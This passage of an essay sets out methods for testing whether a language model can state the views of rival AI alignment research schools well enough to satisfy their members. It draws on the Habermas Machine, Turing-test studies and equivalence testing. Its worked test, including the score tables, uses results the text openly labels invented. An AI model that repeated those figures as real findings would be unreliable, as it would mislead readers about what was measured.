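The best evidence that this kind of correction works comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on more than 5,000 people in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, discussed public policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. One language model drafted many candidate statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions to choose the likely winners, a step that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes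 as a simulated election. Members ranked the chosen statements, criticised the winner in private and then ranked a set of revised statements.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but that comparison involved no criticism or revision. Three further rounds of testing are more relevant. In these, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which everyone wrote criticisms but only some of the new statements used them. The groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher, so the content of the criticisms mattered.

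A research school's adherents should say whether a draft statement of their position gives their reasons and whether it leaves out anything essential. Participants in the Habermas Machine study, who disagreed with one another, instead rated how far they personally agreed with statements meant to express common ground. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. If two adherents of a school make incompatible corrections, the statement should report the disagreement rather than use wording that both can accept.

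Revising a statement in response to criticism can overcorrect it. The Habermas Machine's first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion, but the versions revised after criticism gave minority views too much weight. In a school with a few dozen members, one energetic critic could easily have the same effect. It is safer to collect comments separately from several people and to have someone who hasn't seen the earlier drafts judge the final one.

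*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine repeatedly argue that endorsement isn't enough, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. For a school's statement, this could be as simple as a list showing which comment led to which change. Tessler and colleagues have themselves suggested showing people the system's predictions about their views so that people can correct the predictions.

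*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for participants, who would otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. That may suit a large public consultation, but if a simulated adherent approves a statement, the user learns only that one model accepts another's account.

Alignment researchers can do all this informally by sending a summary of someone's research agenda to that person before publishing it. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* made a similar offer, inviting people to advise AISafety.info on its coverage of their own fields. The main obstacle is that a few dozen researchers can't correct every user's draft, but they could carefully correct one statement and publish it for everyone to use as a source text.

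### Training on the corrections

In 2024, Demski proposed putting such corrections into the model itself. He wanted safety researchers to work with engineers and give models much more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A researcher would highlight a faulty passage and choose or write a correction. The system would then suggest a change to the model's written principles and show how it would affect other answers. The researcher would adjust the change until the effects looked right. Demski intended this to make models better at helping with research, but it would suit descriptions of a school just as well.

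Nobody appears to have tried training on a school's self-description. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, training worked better than any other method, but another model chose the better drafts and no adherents took part. The Habermas Machine provides some evidence that human judgements are worth collecting. Its model for predicting people's rankings was small and dated, but it outperformed a large general-purpose model because Tessler and colleagues trained it on people's preferences.

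Both projects had far more material than a small school could provide. Ri and colleagues trained on 1,716 pairs of articles, and the Habermas Machine learned from 2,110 people. With only a few dozen corrections, a model might learn the preferences of two or three members, or just the phrases they like.

Training can also have unintended effects, and Demski thought Claude's enthusiasm for Constitutional AI was one of them. A model trained on corrections from agent foundations researchers could start to argue for their school, or describe empirical alignment less fairly. Developers would need to have members of both schools judge its statements before and after training.

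Most users can't train a commercial model. As an easier substitute, the school can keep its corrections in a document that users paste into the prompt along with the source texts. Each correction gives the faulty sentence, the better one and the reason for the change. Members can also update the document as soon as they change their minds.

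## A worked test on rival alignment research schools

This test is a design and all its results are invented, but the figures quoted from other people's experiments are real. The test measures whether a model can state the views of first agent foundations and then empirical alignment well enough to satisfy each school's members.

### The protocol

Twenty agent foundations researchers judge answers to ten questions about their school. For each question, a member of the school (the insider), a researcher in empirical alignment (the outsider) and a model each write an answer as if they belonged to the school. The judges therefore make 200 judgements of each source.

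The questions should go beyond what the school's best-known posts already answer, for example:

> A current model starts keeping notes that help it finish long tasks, although nobody trained it to. Does this change your mind about what experiments on current models can teach you?

> Suppose someone proves the theorem you most want, but it applies to no system that anyone has built. What has been gained?

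The test then runs as follows:

1. The tester publishes the analysis plan in advance, including the pass mark, the rules for excluding judgements, the prompt and the exact version of the model.
2. Five insiders who will not be judges answer two questions each, and so do five outsiders. The model answers all ten, and its first answers count. Every answer is 150 to 250 words long.
3. An editor rewrites all thirty answers in one style, and the human authors check that their meaning has survived.
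4. Each judge reads the answers alone and in random order, without knowing how many came from each source. The tester mixes in two deliberately bad answers.
5. For each answer, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 7 for "Would you sign this as a statement of your view?", marks any errors, and then guesses whether a fellow adherent wrote it.
6. At the end, the judge lists any answers that seemed machine-written, any passages they had read before and any authors they recognised.

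Judges say whether they would sign the answer before they guess who wrote it, because deciding that an outsider wrote it may make them reluctant to sign. When marking errors, judges say whether a claim is false, too weak or too strong, and add any reason the answer should have given. If the model answered the first question by saying that such notes would be "useful early data on how goals form", a judge might mark this as too strong and write that nobody yet knows what would make the notes evidence about agency.

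Judges should get a flat fee. Gamba and colleagues tied a quarter of their participants' performance pay to judging others correctly, which makes sense if the aim is to catch pretenders. In this test, that incentive would encourage judges to look for slips in style.

### The scores

| Source (invented results) | Called "one of ours" | Average signing rating | Errors marked per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
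| Insiders | 70% | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Model | 60% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Outsiders | 35% | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The first column gives d-prime, the measure of how well judges tell real statements from imitations. Since z(0.70) is 0.52, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.35) is −0.39,

insiders against model: 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27

insiders against outsiders: 0.52 − (−0.39) = 0.91

The judges rejected 30% of the insiders' answers, so they would reject about the same share from a model that matched the insiders. They told outsiders from insiders fairly well, so they weren't just guessing. The model did much better than the outsiders and 10 points worse than the insiders. This may not mean that it nearly passed, or that it passed if the gap isn't statistically significant.

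### What 200 judgements are worth

Some judges call nearly everything "one of ours" and others are hard to please, so ten verdicts from one judge tell the tester less than single verdicts from ten judges. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers each judge rates from one source, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. With ten answers and a weak correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 200 ÷ 1.9 = 105 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out the same case for test prompts written from a shared template.

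The standard error of the gap between insiders and model is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 105 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 105) ≈ 0.065

and the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 6.5 points, or roughly −3 to 23. The model could be slightly better than the insiders or much worse. If the tester had counted all 200 judgements as independent, the interval would have been about 1 to 19, and the report would have announced a significant difference.

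The interval should be slightly wider still because there are so few judges. Anglin (2026) recommends a second correction, based on the number of people who produced the data, in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. It reduces the 105 judgements to about 92 and widens the interval to roughly −4 to 24. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, one kind of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the first correction alone and 94.7% with both.

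The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and at 0.2 the judgements would be equivalent to only 71 independent ones. A tester with real data can instead use the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which measures the correlation within each group from the scores themselves.

Every judge rated both the insiders and the model, but the calculation so far has treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different judges. A judge who is equally lenient towards both sources adds nothing to the gap. The simplest way to account for this is to average each judge's ten signing ratings for each source and subtract one average from the other. This gives twenty differences, one per judge, which the tester can analyse with an ordinary paired test. If leniency affected both sources equally, the interval for the 10-point gap would shrink back to about 1 to 19. It would shrink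 less if some judges disliked the model's answers in particular, for example because they recognised machine prose.

The questions add uncertainty too. Twenty verdicts on the same answer will resemble each other, because some answers are better than others. In their British experiment, Brand and colleagues allowed for this with a statistical model that included effects for the rater, the writer and the argument. If the correlation between verdicts on the same answer were also 0.1, the 200 judgements would carry only as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the interval would run from −8 to 28. The narrower interval applies only to these ten questions, and users will ask others.

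### Small judge pools

A small school can't solve the problem by asking its members to read more. The table doesn't account for differences between questions and is based on the assumption that leniency doesn't cancel out.

| Judges | Answers per judge from each source | Judgements of each source | Independent judgements they are worth | 95% interval for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 | −8 to 28 |
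| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | −3 to 23 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | −1 to 21 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 | 2 to 18 |

Adding thirty judges to a panel of twenty helps more than having the original twenty read three times as much. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that when judgements are correlated, some effective sample sizes cannot be reached however many judgements each person makes. If the correlation between one judge's verdicts is 0.1, those verdicts can never be worth more than ten independent ones, which limits twenty judges to the equivalent of 200.

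Agent foundations has only a few dozen members, and this test already needs twenty-five of them, but including so much of the school can reduce sampling error. Anglin asks whether a researcher's texts are a sample or the whole population, since only a sample leaves doubt about the rest. Likewise, if the twenty judges were everyone in the school except the five writers, their differences in leniency would no longer cause sampling error, and the interval would again be about 1 to 19. A tester who has persuaded most of a school to take part should say so and give the school's size.

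### Equivalence margins

The interval from −3 to 23 includes zero, so the test has not found a difference between the model and the insiders. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reporting such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none worth mentioning or because it had too few judges. If failing to find a difference counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to run a very small test.

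*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* illustrates the problem. Undergraduates who talked with a person and a model at the same time mistook Llama-3.1 with a persona prompt for the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. This counted as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. But the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so judges may have been able to identify the person nearly two times in three. GPT-4.5's pass was much more convincing, since judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Because passing by this criterion meant confirming a null result, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could detect something. ELIZA won only 23% of its games across both groups of participants, so judges could spot a crude imitation, but they might not have noticed a slightly flawed one. The outsiders and the two bad answers serve the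 same purpose in the present test and have the same limitation.

The remedy is to set an equivalence margin before collecting any data. The margin is how much worse than the insiders the model may do and still pass. If it is 10 percentage points, for example, the model may lose at most one more verdict in ten than a real member. The model passes only if the results rule out a larger shortfall.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which tests separately whether a difference is too large in either direction. The tester here doesn't mind if the model beats the insiders, so only one direction matters. The tester calculates a 90% interval for the gap and checks whether its upper end is below the margin. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which gives a one-sided test its usual 5% error rate.

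| 90% interval for the gap (margin of 10 points) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −6 to 7 | Pass |
| 2 to 9 | Pass, though the model is slightly worse |
| −1 to 21 | Undecided |
| 24 to 46 | Fail |

The third row is the invented result for the model and the fourth is the result for the outsiders. With only 105 independent judgements, the margin of error is slightly more than 10 points, so a model could pass only by scoring a little higher than the insiders. The tester would need about 260 independent judgements of each source, or fifty judges, to give a model exactly as good as the insiders an 80% chance of passing. If judges' leniency cancelled out completely, twenty judges and twelve questions would be enough, again ignoring differences between questions, so it is important that every judge sees every source.

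The signing ratings also need a margin, perhaps half a point. If the twenty differences averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the 90% interval would be 0.15 to 0.85. The judges would be measurably less willing to sign the model's answers, but the true shortfall could be above or below the margin. The tester should decide in advance which measure determines the result, and for a user who wants a faithful statement, it should be the signing question.

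The right margin depends on what the user will do with the answer, so it can't be calculated. A newcomer choosing what to read can tolerate more error than a critic about to publish. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest difference they have enough data to detect, which here would be about 16 points. This reflects what the test can achieve, but it sets the most lenient standard for the school with the fewest judges. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead multiplies the amount by which human annotators differ by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. If two insiders' acceptance rates typically differed by 20 points, a fraction of 0.5 would give a margin of 10. But a research school whose insiders differed more would get a wider margin, which would make the test easier to pass.

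A tester who forgot to set a margin can still report that the results rule out a shortfall of more than 21 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a limit an "exclusion bound" and distinguishes it from a declaration of equivalence. The bound is useful, but the tester should not relabel it as a margin and announce a pass.

### The other direction

Next, twenty empirical alignment researchers judge answers to ten questions about their own school. Agent foundations researchers are now the outsiders, and the model and the rules stay the same.

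| Source | Agent foundations judges | Empirical alignment judges |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 70% | 72% |
| Model | 60% | 68% |
| Outsiders | 35% | 50% |

In these invented results, the model scores 10 points below the insiders on agent foundations and 4 points below them on empirical alignment. The 6-point difference between these gaps has a 95% interval of −12 to 24, so it is too uncertain to show that the model is less fair to agent foundations, the smaller school. Testing whether a model is less fair to one school than to another takes far more data than testing its fairness to either school alone.

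The outsiders' results lean the way David Henderson's argument would predict, since the small school described the large one better than the large one described it. Members of the small school fell 22 points short of the insiders, while the empirical researchers fell 35 points short. But the interval for this 13-point difference, about −5 to 31, also includes zero. The two sets of questions could differ in difficulty too, so the tester should write them in pairs, asking each school, for example, what would change its mind and what it thinks the other school gets wrong.

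### Machine prose

A judge may reject a faithful answer because it sounds like a chatbot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people label articles as written by a person or a model. People who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing. Five frequent users caught 93% of the machine-written articles in the first round and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or made to sound more human.

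The models were from 2024, but alignment researchers probably resemble the frequent users. If they were equally good at spotting machine prose, they would call only about 7% of the model's answers "one of ours", regardless of the answers' claims about agency, and the test would measure how recognisable the prose was.

The obvious guard is to rewrite every answer in one style. A model can do this if it also rewrites the insiders' and outsiders' answers, so that all the answers read equally like machine prose. The instructions should allow it to change wording, sentence structure and punctuation, but not the strength of any claim. Otherwise it may soften the insiders' answers or remove a hedge that made the tested model's answer wrong. Someone who doesn't know where each answer came from should compare the new versions with the originals and list every claim that has become weaker or stronger.

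Even careful rewriting leaves traces of who came up with a text's ideas. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge separately who had written a text's prose and who had come up with its ideas. When a model had written or rewritten a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as human 99% of the time. The experiment didn't test people, who may be much worse at this.

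Some traces of machine authorship are also good reasons to reject an answer. The models in this experiment associated precise technical detail with human ideas, and they recognised Claude's opinion pieces partly because the pieces conceded a point to the other side before answering it. If an agent foundations researcher finds an answer vague, or finds a concession that nobody in the school would make, the fault is in the content. Removing every trace would hide these faults from the judges.

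The signing question deals with this better, because a judge can think "a model wrote this" and still sign it. Prejudice can still affect the result, though. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who expect a model to be biased against them trust it less, and they may also be less willing to sign what it writes. A tester can measure this in a pilot by showing half the judges an insider's answer in its original words and the other half a machine-rewritten version. If the meaning hasn't changed and judges sign the rewritten version less often, the difference shows how much sounding like a machine lowers the signing rate.

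### Copied answers and familiar authors

A model may answer by repeating a post that every judge has read. That answer would be faithful, but it wouldn't show whether the model could answer a question the post doesn't cover. New hypothetical cases make copying harder, much as Asghari and Biały's invented world did. The tester can also search the answers for long word sequences copied from the school's texts and exclude any passage that a judge remembers reading. The same rules must apply to the insiders, who may reuse their own posts out of habit.

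Judges may recognise colleagues as well as posts. In a school of a few dozen people, an unusual example can identify its author, and a judge who recognises a respected colleague is unlikely to attribute the answer to an outsider. This raises the insider baseline for reasons unrelated to fidelity and makes the model look worse.

Desai and colleagues tested how easily models recognise authors from a single text. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous machine-learning conference reviews whose authorship had never been public. In journals that publish their reviews, it named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of those who hadn't. Rewriting one set of private reviews cut two other models' success from about 41% to 15%, but rewriting research papers cut Claude Opus 5.5's success only from 35% to 31%.

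These results are for models, and nobody knows how well twenty colleagues would do. Still, the results suggest removing citations of the writer's own work and choosing insiders who haven't already published on the question. Judges can then report whom they recognised, and the tester can calculate the verdict with and without those judgements and should report both if they differ.

### Divided schools and weak insiders

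Two judges who define the school differently may reject the same answer, one as too broad and the other as too narrow. Comparing the signing rating with the guess about authorship helps to separate disagreement from error:

| | Would sign | Would not sign |
|---|---|---|
| "One of ours" | Faithful, for this judge | Probably the view of another part of the school |
| "Not one of ours" | Style gave it away, or it is too general to be distinctive | Probably misstates the school |

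Before the test, judges can also answer a few questions about issues known to divide members, such as whether theories of agency should make predictions about current models. The tester then reports each side's ratings as well as the average, since the average alone could hide a split. The groups would be too small to set separate pass marks, though. Five judges would provide the equivalent of only about 26 independent judgements of each source, and the 95% interval for a 10-point gap would run from −16 to 36. The errors that judges mark are therefore more useful than the percentages for these groups.

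Insiders who write badly cause the opposite problem to famous ones, because they lower the standard the model has to meet. A good researcher may be bad at explaining a school in 200 words. Using five insiders limits the effect of any one bad writer, and the tester can let them revise their answers after a member who isn't judging has pointed out anything unclear. The model shouldn't get the same help if the aim is to test its unaided answers. The tester should state in advance how good the insiders' baseline has to be, and mustn't discard insiders' answers after seeing the scores. For example, the test could be void unless insiders beat outsiders by at least 20 points. That rule would have exposed the problem in Brand and colleagues' experiment, where non-vegans liked their own side's reasons no better than the other side's.

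### A model grader in place of adherents

Because the schools have so few adherents, a tester may want a model to judge in their place. Repeated ratings from one model are far from independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on an answer-checking test. Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges were worth about two independent ones.

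*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model can replace a human judge. The procedure repeatedly draws at least three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's and measures how much disagreement rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. The test often needs about 100 items, but the agent foundations judges rated only 32, including the two bad answers. It also makes sense only where the human judges agree reasonably well, and a model can pass while misjudging what a minority would accept.

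It is more realistic to use a model alongside the adherents. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every answer and experts rate a random selection. The experts' ratings then correct the model's errors, so the final estimate remains valid even if the model is a poor judge. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict. To match the precision of 200 expert ratings, the tester needs at least

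200 × (1 − R²)

expert ratings, however many the model adds. With an R² of 0.7, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings would be enough. With an R² of 0.3, the tester would still need more than 140 expert ratings, and a model that understands a school poorly will probably also be poor at predicting its members' ratings.

Kim's method can't supply the insider baseline either, because adherents still have to write those answers. It is better suited to later tests. Once adherents have rated one model's answers, a grader checked against their ratings can screen hundreds of answers from the next version, and the adherents need to read only a random sample.
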